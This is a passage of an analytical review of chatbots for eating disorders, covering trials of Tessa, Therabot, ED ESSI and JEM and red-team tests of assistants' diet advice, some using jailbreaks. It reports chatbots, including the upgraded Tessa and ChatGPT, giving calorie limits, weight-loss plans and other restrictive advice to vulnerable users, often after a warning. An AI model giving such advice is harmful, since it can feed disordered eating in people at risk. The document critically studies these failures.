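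People who used the chatbot improved more than the comparison group in all three trials. The ED ESSI effect sizes in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Chatbot use | Extra improvement with the chatbot (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | Eight conversations of about ten minutes | Weight and shape concerns: 0.20 at three months, 0.19 at six |
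| Therabot | 210 adults, 89 of them at high risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | Four weeks of daily prompts, then four weeks of optional use | Weight concerns: 0.82 at four weeks, 0.63 at eight |
| ED ESSI | 60 patients waiting for eating disorder treatment | Information sheets on the same topics | One 30-minute session | EDE-Q: about 0.3 at one month, 0.5 at three |

### Tessa as the researchers tested it

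Tessa delivered a shortened version of an online prevention programme that uses cognitive behavioural therapy. The women in its trial were 21 on average. Those who used Tessa worried slightly less about their weight and shape than the women on the waiting list, but were no less attached to thinness as an ideal and no less depressed or anxious. Their overall eating disorder symptoms were milder than those of the waiting-list group at three months (d = 0.29) but not at six.

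After six months, the odds of still being free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high for women who used Tessa as for those on the waiting list (odds ratio 2.13, confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). For example, if 80% of the women on the waiting list had stayed free of one, nearly 90% of those who used Tessa would have.

That would be a large benefit from 80 minutes of conversation, and it is hard to reconcile with such a small change in average worry. If scores follow a bell curve and a fifth of the waiting list crossed the threshold for a disorder, improving everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations would produce an odds ratio of about 1.4. The confidence interval includes 1.4, so the real effect on new cases may be well below the published estimate. The researchers say only that Tessa "may" reduce new cases.

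Even the scripted Tessa sometimes replied badly. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes problems its developers had while refining the script, such as unanticipated replies from users. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) quotes a user who wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends. Tessa encouraged her to keep recognising her great qualities. The paper also argues that Tessa was never purely rule-based, because it used a proprietary algorithm to choose among replies. The list of replies was fixed, though, so a bad choice could do no more harm than the worst reply on it.

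### How Tessa came to give weight-loss advice

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that had funded Tessa's development, put the chatbot on its website in February 2022. In a "systems upgrade" later that year, Cass, the company that ran it there, added a question-and-answer feature that could generate new replies, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The version in the trial did not have this feature.

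Complaints started in October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder association, had received messages from Tessa that encouraged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones such as fruit. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said this text came from the script, not the generative feature. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said her team had not written it. If both are right, someone had also changed the script.

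In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, heard that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa. She asked the chatbot how it supported people with eating disorders. It suggested healthy eating habits and, when she asked for details, gave her a weekly weight-loss target, a daily calorie limit and a recommended calorie deficit. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that her Instagram post also mentioned weekly body measurements and a claim that people can safely pursue weight loss during recovery. Fortune (2023) reports that Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, reproduced the problem. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots.

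NEDA's explanation changed over the following days. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, first blamed "bad actors" trying to trick the chatbot, and said that the arrangement with Cass did not allow generated text. She told VentureBeat (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023) that traffic had risen by 600% the week before and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had been "off". Later she said that Cass had added the generative feature without NEDA's knowledge or approval. Rauws, who at first could not explain how a "closed system" produced such advice, said that NEDA's contract covered the change.

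The generative feature is a much more likely cause of Maxwell's conversation than an attack, since she began with an ordinary question. The two organisations still disagree about who agreed to the feature. Linardon's description of the withdrawn chatbot as rule-based is misleading because it fits the version in the trial better than the one Maxwell used.

The 0.1% figure may also understate how often the chatbot gave bad replies to people asking about weight loss. About 25 of the 25,000 messages were bad, but most of the 25,000 may have had nothing to do with dieting. If only 100 were replies to someone asking about weight loss, and all 25 bad messages were among them, a quarter of those replies would have been bad.

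Nobody has shown that Tessa's advice made anyone ill. Maxwell was testing the chatbot and recognised its advice as dangerous for people with eating disorders, so her screenshots are good evidence of what it sent, but not of how following such advice affects users. She acknowledged that the advice might sound benign to most people. Much of it was conventional weight-loss advice, which supervised programmes also give. It was alarming mainly because NEDA's website attracts people with eating disorders.

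### Therabot and the staff behind it

Therabot resembles an AI assistant more than Tessa did in its trial, because it can write a new reply to anything a user types. But its developers at Dartmouth College trained it on therapy dialogues prepared by experts, and staff read its replies after it sent them.

Heinz and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Many met the criteria for more than one of these. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) says in one place that some participants had a diagnosed eating disorder. Linardon notes, however, that the eating disorder group was at risk and had no established disorder, so the trial is evidence about preventing eating disorders rather than treating them.

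Among people at risk of an eating disorder, concern about weight and body image fell by 19% on average with Therabot. The questionnaire measures worry about weight and dieting, so it could miss a change in fasting, bingeing or purging. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the effect a confidence interval of 0.26 to 1.37 at four weeks and 0.07 to 1.18 at eight, so the benefit could be slight or very large.

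Therabot's estimated effect at four weeks is about four times Tessa's at three months. This doesn't show that generated text works better than a script, because people used Therabot for six hours on average, several times the length of Tessa's whole course, and the researchers measured its effect sooner. Both trials compared the chatbot with a waiting list, so some of the benefit in each may come from getting attention or expecting to improve. About 27% of participants in the Therabot trial were also getting other treatment.

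Staff contacted participants 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. These counts cover all 106 Therabot users, not just those at risk of an eating disorder. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,500 in total. Staff made about one correction for every eight users, or one for every 2,100 replies if Therabot answered each message once.

NEDA reported that one in 1,000 of Tessa's messages was bad. The two organisations probably used different standards, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but both chatbots made errors. In Dartmouth's trial of Therabot, someone was reading the conversations and could contact the user. People use AI assistants without that supervision, and the trial can't show how Therabot would perform under those conditions. Dartmouth quotes Michael Heinz, the trial's lead author, warning that no generative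 AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

### ED ESSI for people waiting for treatment

The ED ESSI trial is the only one of the three in which every participant was seeking treatment for an eating disorder. The 60 participants were on the waiting lists of outpatient clinics in Australia, and ten had anorexia. The chatbot assessed their symptoms and used short videos and activities to explain the effects of starvation, what keeps eating disorders going and why regular eating helps recovery.

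This trial also had the best comparison group. The control participants received information sheets that covered the same subjects and took about as long to read, so the information alone is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups. But the researchers didn't test whether either group had understood or remembered the information. They could check chatbot use in the login records, but they relied on control participants to report whether they had read the sheets. Participants also knew which group they were in.

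The average EDE-Q score fell from 4.0 to 3.1 over three months in the chatbot group, and from 4.0 to 3.7 in the control group. The 0.6-point gap is large for a half-hour session, but with only 30 people in each group, its confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 1.2 points. The paper's conclusion also lists depression among the improvements, although the change in depression did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.25).

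Some of the later improvement may have come from therapy. By three months, 28 people in the chatbot group had started treatment, compared with 21 in the control group. Counting those who had none, the chatbot group averaged about 4.6 sessions per person and the control group about 3.0. But the groups already differed by 0.4 points after one month, when about half of each group had started treatment, so therapy is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

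More of the chatbot group than the control group started treatment, which is encouraging given the concern that software might delay it. The researchers suggest that early improvement made people more likely to start. However, all nine people in the control group who had not started said they couldn't afford it, so differences in income may explain part of the gap. Four of the nine also doubted that they could recover, and a chatbot might plausibly change that belief.

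The researchers report no adverse events. The chatbot's risk alert went off once, and the participant said they had triggered it by accident. This is weak evidence of safety, because with no events among 30 people, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. The trial also excluded anyone whose doctor considered them at high medical or psychiatric risk.

### JEM in public use

JEM, a scripted chatbot that teaches people about eating disorders and body image, has had no randomised trial. Its developers released it in Australia without one because demand for support was high during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who used it during its first six months in each country.

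Of the 230 respondents, 57% had come to JEM because they thought they might have an eating disorder. Respondents were mostly satisfied, and about two-thirds intended to seek further support. In separate surveys, people rated their mood and body image before and after short exercises, and many felt somewhat better afterwards. For example, average anxiety among Australians who tried an exercise on unhelpful thoughts fell from 63 to 54 out of 100.

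The evaluation had no control group and did not measure eating disorder symptoms. Respondents chose whether to answer, and there were fewer than three completed surveys for every 100 chatbot sessions. People who disliked JEM may have left without completing one.

Users reported no adverse events, but people used JEM anonymously and no staff monitored its conversations, so the researchers would have learned of most problems only if a user told them. NEDA learned of Tessa's weight-loss advice that way. When JEM can't match a question to its script, it tells the user that it is a simple bot, points to its menu and lists crisis services, a safeguard that the upgraded Tessa lacked.

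### Diet advice and later versions

None of these trials gave anyone a meal plan, a calorie target or weight-loss tips, so they can't show what happens when people who are ill or at risk get ordinary diet advice from an assistant. They do show that a chatbot can help these people when specialists design it to reduce their worry about weight or encourage regular eating. The developers tested their own chatbots, and Linardon calls for independent trials that compare a chatbot with another active treatment.

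Other published chatbot research doesn't fill this gap. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* reports a trial of Topity, a chatbot aimed at improving body image. In *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues tested parts of a chatbot that encourages people with eating disorders to seek care. A ten-day field study of a language-model chatbot involved people with eating disorders but had no control group.

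Two newer trials use Wysa, a scripted chatbot platform. One had a recruitment target of 400 at-risk American teenagers, half of whom would wait six months for the chatbot. Its registration, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), gave May 2026 as the expected end date, but no results have appeared. The other has a target of 800 adults with eating disorders, who will get different combinations of the chatbot's components for eight weeks. According to Veeva's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Optimization*, its exclusion criteria include anorexia, atypical anorexia and high suicidality, so it will provide little evidence about the people for whom a calorie target is probably most dangerous.

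BiotechHunter's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Optimization* gives July 2029 as the completion date for the adult trial. A scripted chatbot can stay the same for that long if its operator doesn't update it, but companies regularly replace the models behind AI assistants. Linardon lists changes in behaviour after software updates among the known risks. By the time a trial of an assistant's diet advice reported its results, the version it tested could easily be out of use. The results would remain useful only if researchers also checked how later versions answered the same questions.

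## Tests of the diet advice that assistants give

None of the chatbot trials involved a request for a diet. The evidence on how assistants answer such requests comes from simpler studies, in which researchers write the requests, send them to a model and grade the answers. These studies examine the advice but not whether anyone follows it. Their results also depend heavily on who wrote the requests and what they counted as a bad answer.

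### Openly dangerous requests

The best-known tests come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that wants tighter regulation of AI companies. In June 2023 its staff wrote 20 requests, using research on eating disorders and posts from eating disorder forums, and sent them to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI. The staff asked for extreme diets, ways to purge and ways to hide uneaten food, among other things. Hardly any of the requests resembled an ordinary question about losing weight.

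The group's headline figure, that AI tools produced harmful content for 41% of prompts, combines three tests. Chatbots gave harmful answers to 23% of plain requests. When staff repeated those requests with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round a model's safeguards, the figure was 67%. In the third test, staff asked image generators for pictures of extreme thinness and judged 32% of the results harmful. The 23% figure is the most relevant to someone who simply asks a question, but the rate varied widely between chatbots. Bard gave harmful answers to ten of the 20 plain requests, ChatGPT to four and My AI to none.

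Nearly all the harmful text answers (94%) warned that the content might be dangerous and advised the user to see a professional, but they still included the content. Some people who use calorie-tracking apps have described similar warnings as motivating.

For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), staff posed as a 13-year-old girl fixated on weight loss and talked to ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the group's conversations on this and other topics, in which ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. Staff also sent 20 new eating disorder requests to the model 20 times each. They judged 264 of the 400 answers (66%) harmful, meaning they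 could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour.

The group concluded that ChatGPT had not become safer since 2023 because 66% is more than 41%, but the two figures aren't comparable, since the 41% includes other companies' products, jailbreaks and images. ChatGPT's own rate for plain requests in 2023 was 20%, which isn't comparable with 66% either, because the requests were different. The 400 answers also came from one model responding to just 20 requests, so they provide less information than answers to 400 different requests would.

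In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) took ten eating disorder requests from a later report by the group and sent them to three newer OpenAI models, 100 times each.

| Test | Model | Eating disorder answers judged harmful | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, plain requests | ChatGPT, Bard and My AI | 14 of 60 (23%) | Campaign staff |
| 2023, with jailbreaks | The same three | 40 of 60 (67%) | Campaign staff |
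| 2025, new requests | GPT-4o | 264 of 400 (66%) | Campaign staff |
| 2026, requests from a later report | GPT-5 | 18% | A language model |
| 2026, requests from a later report | GPT-5.1 | 58% | A language model |
| 2026, requests from a later report | GPT-5.2 | 54% | A language model |

*Beyond Simulations* has six authors, four of whom work for the company that makes Ash, a mental health chatbot. Ash scored better than all three OpenAI models, with 8.4% of its answers judged harmful. Their jobs give the four an interest in that result, but don't explain why GPT-5 did so much better than its successors.

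The measured rate of harm seems to depend heavily on who judges the answers. The technology journalist Tom Quinn reports that the campaign group found harmful content in 63 of 120 answers from GPT-5 (53%) across eating disorders, self-harm and drugs, compared with 52 of 120 from GPT-4o. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. Stamatis and colleagues used requests from the same report, but their rates for GPT-5 average only about 20% across the same topics. The model's settings or an update could explain some of that gap, and a stricter definition of harm could explain the rest.

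The results also depend on which requests are tested. The same three OpenAI models responded appropriately almost every time to a different set of blatantly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A percentage for how often an assistant gives harmful eating disorder advice is therefore hard to interpret without the list of requests used. The campaign group's tests are good evidence that someone who set out to get dangerous material from these models often could, but they are poor evidence about the much larger number of people who ask for an ordinary diet.

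### Meal plans for teenagers

Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026), in *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, tested a more typical request. In October 2025 they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Chat and Perplexity for weight-loss plans for four imaginary 15-year-olds, a boy and a girl who were overweight and a boy and a girl with obesity. Each prompt, written in Turkish, gave the teenager's age, sex, height and weight and asked for three days of meals and snacks, but set no calorie target. The five assistants produced 60 days of meals in total.

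A dietitian who specialises in adolescents wrote a one-day plan for each teenager, following Turkish and international guidelines. The researchers used nutrition software to compare the plans.

The assistants' plans averaged 695 fewer kilocalories a day than the dietitian's, a shortfall of about 30% based on the paper's other figures. Individual days ranged from slightly more energy than the dietitian's plan to a shortfall about twice the average.

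| | Share of energy, dietitian | Share of energy, assistants | Average shortfall in the assistants' plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | 44–46% | 32.4–36.3% | 115 g a day |
| Protein | 18–20% | 21.5–23.7% | 20 g a day |
| Fat | 36–37% | 41.5–44.5% | 16 g a day |

The assistants' plans were low in everything, but especially in carbohydrate. Protein made up a larger share of their energy only because the total was so much smaller, and the paper's discussion wrongly describes the 20-gram difference as an increase. Petrova (2026) reports in *Popular AI chatbots generate unsafe diet plans for teenagers* that the study's lead author suggested the models had absorbed popular high-protein, low-carbohydrate diets from the internet. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

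The results for vitamins and minerals are less clear, and show inconsistency more than a general deficiency. Some assistants' plans contained more vitamin D, folate or calcium than the dietitian's. Iron and zinc varied a lot between assistants, and no assistant's plans were consistently close to the dietitian's.

Part of the energy gap arose because the assistants and the dietitian planned for different goals. Every prompt asked for weight loss, and the assistants planned for it. The guidelines the dietitian followed recommend that overweight teenagers without obesity hold their weight steady or gain it more slowly as they grow, so the dietitian cut energy only for the two with obesity. If the dietitian had made the same cut for all four, the average gap would have been about a third smaller. For the two overweight teenagers, the more basic problem was that the assistants planned a diet the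 guidelines advise against.

The study also used one dietitian's plan as the correct answer for each teenager, though another dietitian might have planned differently. Its statistical tests treated the 60 days as independent, although they came from only 20 combinations of assistant and teenager. This makes the estimates look more precise than they are, but it can't explain an energy gap this large.

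No teenager wrote the prompts or followed the plans. A real 15-year-old might leave out their height, ask for something more extreme or ignore most of the plan. All four imaginary teenagers had a high body weight, so the study doesn't show what the assistants would plan for a teenager of normal weight who wanted to be thinner, which is the more worrying case for anorexia.

Petrova's headline calls the plans unsafe, but the researchers measured nutrients, not effects on health or eating disorder symptoms. A 30% shortfall does not by itself show a risk of an eating disorder, since average symptoms fell on the much stricter diets in Fast Track to Health. But a teenager who asks for a moderate diet and gets a severe one from an assistant has no dietitian checking on them.

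Some evidence on meal planning is more favourable. Bilen and colleagues cite a systematic review in which most studies found ChatGPT's meal planning reasonably accurate. They also cite an experiment in which its calorie errors shrank when the prompt gave a calorie target. But if someone with anorexia asks for a dangerously low target, an accurate plan is less safe than one that overshoots.

Newer models have made similar errors. *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* reports a February 2026 test in which ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 were asked to write diets for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which people must limit phenylalanine, a component of protein, but still need some of it. Of the 48 plans, 36 contained less phenylalanine than prescribed. The models may have set the amount low because too much phenylalanine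 is toxic to these patients, so the result is weak evidence about calorie targets.

### Ordinary and restrictive requests compared

The meal-plan study used one kind of request, and none of the imaginary teenagers mentioned an eating disorder. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, varied both what users reveal about themselves and what they ask for. They built 11,712 prompts by joining a context to a request, each of which could be neutral or risky:

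- A neutral context gives a general aim, such as eating well or losing weight.
- A risky context mentions an eating disorder. In most of these prompts the user has the disorder, but in a few the user claims to be a doctor or to be asking for a friend.
- A neutral request asks for a meal suggestion or an ordinary meal plan, or whether the user can eat a food such as butter.
- A risky request asks for a meal plan with a very low calorie limit, or whether the user can eat something that isn't food, such as sand.

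The researchers sent every prompt to Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, three models that anyone can download. They chose these models partly so that others could repeat the test. Each model has 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is small by current standards. The models received each prompt with no earlier conversation and no instructions about how to behave.

A program searched the answers for typical phrases and sorted them into full refusals, partial refusals and answers with no refusal. When the context was neutral, the models seldom refused even a risky request. Llama fully refused 16% of these, Gemma 2% and Qwen none. When both the context and the request were risky, full refusals rose to 97% for Llama, 83% for Gemma and 70% for Qwen.

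These rates are limited evidence about diet advice, because the researchers' templates imply that only one in 11 of the risky requests with a neutral context asked for a very low-calorie plan. The others asked about eating things that aren't food. The program counted a direct answer, such as telling the user not to eat sand, as "no refusal", so a high rate of "no refusal" includes many sensible answers.

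The better evidence is a review of 268 of the answers by one of the paper's authors, a clinician specialising in eating disorders. The clinician rated an answer unsafe if it could plausibly sustain restrictive, compulsive or reassurance-seeking eating, even if it included a warning. The table gives the number of unsafe answers among those that contained advice, and lists full refusals separately.

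| Context | Request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 1 of 23 unsafe (4%) | 7 of 22 unsafe (32%); 1 refusal | 7 of 23 unsafe (30%) |
| Neutral | Risky | 15 of 21 unsafe (71%) | 15 of 21 unsafe (71%) | 15 of 21 unsafe (71%) |
| Risky | Neutral | 21 of 23 unsafe (91%) | 23 refusals | 10 of 15 unsafe (67%); 8 refusals |
| Risky | Risky | 15 of 22 unsafe (68%) | 0 of 7 unsafe; 15 refusals | 9 of 10 unsafe (90%); 13 refusals |

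Pucci and colleagues report that only 93 of the 208 answers that gave advice (44.7%) were safe. The clinician also rated all 60 full refusals safe, and including them raises the share to 57%. The paper's introduction puts the unsafe share in risky contexts at 68.2%, but the share was higher in the worst cases. When a risky context came with an ordinary request, 91% of Qwen's answers were unsafe. Llama often refused when both the context and the request were risky, but nine of the ten answers in which it gave advice were unsafe.

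Restrictive requests that don't mention an eating disorder are probably the most important for an assistant. No model fully refused any of these 21 prompts, and each gave 15 unsafe answers. The identical counts suggest that the rating depended mainly on the request, not the model. The six safe answers from each model may have been about things that aren't food, since the clinician found that models handled obvious physical danger better than risky diets. If so, nearly every very low-calorie plan was rated unsafe.

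Gemma refused every ordinary request that came with a risky context but gave advice on every restrictive request that came without one. It evidently reacted much more to the mention of a disorder than to the diet itself. Many people with an eating disorder never mention it, so a safeguard that works this way would miss them.

### How far to trust the ratings

The 268 answers do not represent the full set well. Qwen fully refused 70% of the prompts with both a risky context and a risky request, but none of the 22 such prompts that the clinician saw. A random sample would almost never produce that result.

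The mix of requests probably explains it. In the full set, 83% of prompts asked whether the user could eat a particular item. Qwen fully refused 59% of these but only 4% of requests for meal suggestions or plans, even though about 95% of the meal requests came with a risky context. Gemma fully refused 94% of the meal requests and Llama 72%. For diet advice, these figures are more informative than the overall refusal rates. The three models are similar in size, so the differences presumably come from how their developers trained them.

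Nobody else rated the answers for safety. Two people labelled the refusals and reached perfect agreement only after discussing their differences, and their agreement doesn't show whether another clinician would call the same answers unsafe. Clinicians could reasonably disagree, particularly when someone who says they have anorexia asks for an ordinary meal plan. Therapists who use enhanced CBT encourage patients to eat planned meals and snacks, so a generous, regular plan might help such a person. The sample answer that Pucci and colleagues print is less reassuring because it lists small, measured portions, which a person with anorexia could easily treat as upper limits.

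That answer also begins by recommending an eating disorder specialist. Pucci and colleagues call this pattern disclaimer-compliance, where an answer contains a statement of concern and a suggestion to get professional help, followed by the diet. The Associated Press saw the same pattern in the campaign group's conversations with ChatGPT. A warning may lead some users to seek help, but a test that counts warnings as safe behaviour would overstate how safe these answers are.

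The clinician was also strict about ordinary requests from people who revealed nothing risky, rating 15 of the 69 answers unsafe. The clinician faulted some of them for dividing food into healthy and less healthy, recommending moderation or suggesting stereotypical diet foods. Most people who read such an answer don't have an eating disorder and would probably come to no harm, so the ratings are best understood as judgements about how an answer might affect a vulnerable user.

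The perfect score for refusals should also be read with caution. None of the 60 refusals was rated unsafe, but the true rate of unsafe refusals could still be as high as about 5%. More importantly, the clinician judged what the answer contained, and a refusal contains no diet advice. The rating doesn't measure what happens if the user feels rejected or gets the same plan elsewhere. Specialists whom Pucci and colleagues consulted warned that just pointing people to an official factsheet may not work, especially for isolated users who want someone to talk to.

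### Food noise

Pucci and colleagues also checked the answers for "food noise". In clinical research, the term means persistent, unwanted thoughts about food that cause distress or harm, but they use it for language that might provoke such thoughts. They compiled lists of words and phrases connected with calories, quantities, restriction, mealtimes, cooking methods, feeling full, "healthy" foods and diet culture (the set of beliefs that treats thinness and strict eating as virtues). For each list, they counted the answers that contained at least one match.

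When both the context and the request were neutral, depending on the model, 79% to 87% of answers contained a diet-culture term and 74% to 86% contained a restriction term. The researchers conclude that even people who ask ordinary questions get a lot of this language.

The lists are too broad to support a strong conclusion. They include words such as "fresh", "small", "banana" and "grilled", so an assistant could hardly suggest a meal without using one. Advice to eat a small snack between meals would count as restriction, even though it encourages eating more often.

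The results of Pucci and colleagues give reason to doubt their view that food noise is a useful stand-in for safety. For neutral requests in a neutral context, Qwen used diet-culture terms more often than the other two models, but the clinician rated its answers the safest.

Measures of how these terms change with risk can also mislead. The share of Llama's answers with a restriction term fell from 86% when both parts were neutral to 5% when both were risky, mainly because Llama refused nearly all the risky requests. Among answers that gave advice, these terms made up 9.4% of the words when both parts were neutral and 9.8% when both were risky, so the few answers that gave advice in the risky case were no more carefully worded by this measure. Llama's wording was slightly more careful when an ordinary request came with a risky context (8.2%).

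The idea behind the measure is still reasonable, since an assistant can often suggest a dinner without giving portion weights or praising "clean" food. In a better test, clinicians and people with eating disorders would rate whole sentences, because the effect of a word like "small" depends on the rest of the sentence.

### Replies to real posts

The tests described so far used requests that researchers or campaigners had written. *Generative AI for eating disorders* (Yim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) instead used 3,634 real posts from eating disorder communities on Reddit, along with 22,359 replies from other members. All were from before the COVID-19 pandemic, so people wrote them without AI assistants in mind. The researchers had four AI models (GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral) answer each post as a peer supporter.

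The AI replies were generally longer, more polite, more repetitive and less creative than the human replies. Their empathy varied by model. These results come from software that analyses word choice, so they describe style and not whether a reply would help.

Clinicians also checked 100 of the AI replies for possible harm. They found replies that might reinforce eating disorder behaviours or that assumed weight loss was desirable, and general health advice that ignored the emotion or circumstances in the post. Every model produced some harmful content, some more than others. The assumption about weight loss is the most relevant to diet advice, because someone seeking support on an eating disorder forum may get a suggestion that would be fine for most people but is wrong for them.

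The clinicians did not review the human replies for harm, so the study can't show whether the models were more dangerous than the forum. Forum members can also encourage each other to restrict their eating, and a vulnerable user who doesn't ask an assistant may well ask them instead. Most of the posts were requests for support from other members, not for a diet plan, and the researchers had told the models to act as peers. An assistant with its usual instructions might reply differently.

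Linardon describes more encouraging results from studies that asked models directly about eating disorders. When given written case descriptions, ChatGPT-5 identified eating disorders and recommended evidence-based treatment more consistently than clinicians or members of the public did. In another study, three models gave generally accurate answers to parents' questions about anorexia.

These findings are compatible with those of Yim and colleagues. People asking for a diet usually don't list their symptoms or ask for a judgement, as a case description does. A model can identify a very low-calorie plan as dangerous for someone with anorexia and still write one for a user who says only that they want to eat well. If this is what happens, training assistants to respond differently is more likely to help than teaching them more about eating disorders.

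### Which results may be out of date

AI companies have replaced or updated most of the models in these tests, so the exact rates of bad answers are the results least likely to still hold in late 2026. The campaign group's 2023 figures are now only of historical interest. It tested GPT-4o before October 2025, when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

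Pucci and colleagues' refusal rates are an especially poor guide to today's leading assistants. The three models they tested date from 2024 and are far smaller than those behind the main commercial products, which may also have extra instructions, filters and a memory of earlier conversations. But anyone can download the small models and build an app with them, so the results remain relevant to some products people use.

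Stamatis and colleagues judged answers from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 harmful about three times as often as answers from the older GPT-5. The trend is better on the blatantly unsafe requests, where all three models scored close to 100%, compared with 89% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. Developers may have largely solved the most obvious cases but made less progress on requests that look more like ordinary dieting.

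The energy shortfall in the teenagers' meal plans could also have shrunk, because current models should be better at adding up the calories in a menu. But an assistant that counts correctly could still plan weight loss for a 15-year-old who doesn't need it, unless it questions the goal. The weakness that Pucci and colleagues found in responses to restrictive requests without a disclosure could persist for the same reason, although such requests contain enough information for a capable model to notice the danger.

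Repeating these tests on current assistants would require few resources. Pucci and colleagues plan to release their prompts, and a new study could focus on the requests for meals and leave out the questions about sand. It would need several clinicians to rate the answers independently, without knowing which model produced them.

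## Tests of whether assistants notice a vulnerable user

Brittany Matheson, an eating disorder specialist at Stanford University, said in an interview for Winecoff and Klyman's *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025) that a doughnut is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but may be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. If the right answer depends this much on the person, an assistant needs some way to tell users apart.

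Researchers have used two main ways to test whether models notice vulnerable users. Models recognise an eating disorder in a written case more reliably than clinicians do, but they often answer questions from an eating disorder forum with the sort of diet advice they would give anyone.

### Seven risks

Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 people who treat, study or campaign about eating disorders, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They asked which uses of AI seemed risky and sorted the answers into seven groups.

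| Risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| General advice on diet and health | Calorie targets, "healthy" weight ranges, ordinary meal plans |
| Encouraging disordered behaviours | Ways to purge, suppress hunger or lose weight dangerously fast |
| Helping to conceal symptoms | Tips for hiding weight loss or purging from family |
| Creating "thinspiration", which presents thinness as an ideal to aim for | Images of very thin bodies, before-and-after pictures, idealised accounts of a day's eating |
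| Reinforcing negative beliefs about oneself | Agreeing with a user's harsh view of their body, or rating their looks |
| Promoting excessive focus on the body | Workouts for one body part, relaxation exercises that draw attention to the stomach |
| Perpetuating narrow views of eating disorders | Implying that only thin, white young women have them |

A model needs no information about the user to refuse a request for purging instructions. Deciding when to withhold general diet advice is harder, because the same advice is fine for most people. One expert, Christine Peat, pointed out that ChatGPT may give standard public health guidance to someone who wants to lose weight without any information about whether that person has disordered eating. Another expert said that people with anorexia may treat information about a "normal" diet as a set of rules. Some users of calorie-tracking apps described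 their daily limit the same way.

Clinicians judge what a question means partly from the patient's tone, history and body language. Savannah Erwin, a clinical researcher, said that if a patient asks why they need so many calories, a clinician may respond to the worry behind the question instead of arguing about the number. An assistant has only the text and usually answers the question as asked.

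The list is expert opinion. Winecoff and Klyman recruited the experts through their own contacts and did not measure how often models do any of these things. The experts also disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful. But the list covers topics that some earlier tests left out. For example, the first safety benchmark from MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, covered eating disorders but excluded dieting advice and negative body image.

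### Forum questions with matched descriptions

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, turned the seven risks into a test:

1. They collected posts from an online eating disorder forum, used a language model to pick out those that asked for help, and drew 100 at random. After dropping three very short ones, they had 97 questions.
2. For each question, a language model wrote a short description of the user in the style of pro-anorexia profiles on X. About 70% of these descriptions contained an explicit signal, such as a statement that the user was relapsing.
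3. A script added two details to each description, chosen from race (White, Black or Asian), gender (female or male) and body mass index, or BMI (low or high). The possible pairs gave 16 versions of each description.
4. They sent every question to three models, once alone and once with each of the 16 descriptions. That made 1,649 prompts per model.
5. Another model, Claude, graded the answers for each of the seven risks.

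The three models were GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, all of which anyone can download. They are newer and larger than the models Pucci and colleagues tested. The question is the same in all 17 versions, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the description.

The questions contained many implicit signals, such as forum shorthand for the lowest weight the writer hoped to reach. A model that detected them would have had good reason to respond carefully, even without a description.

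Wang and colleagues describe the source of the questions inconsistently. In their abstract and conclusion they call it a pro-anorexia community, but in their methods section they name ED Support Forum and describe it as offering support to people affected by eating disorders. The difference matters because someone on a pro-anorexia site probably wants to lose weight, while someone on a support forum may want to stop restricting. Wang and colleagues have not released the questions, which they say could trigger vulnerable people, so outsiders can't check which kind of user wrote most of them.

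### How the score works

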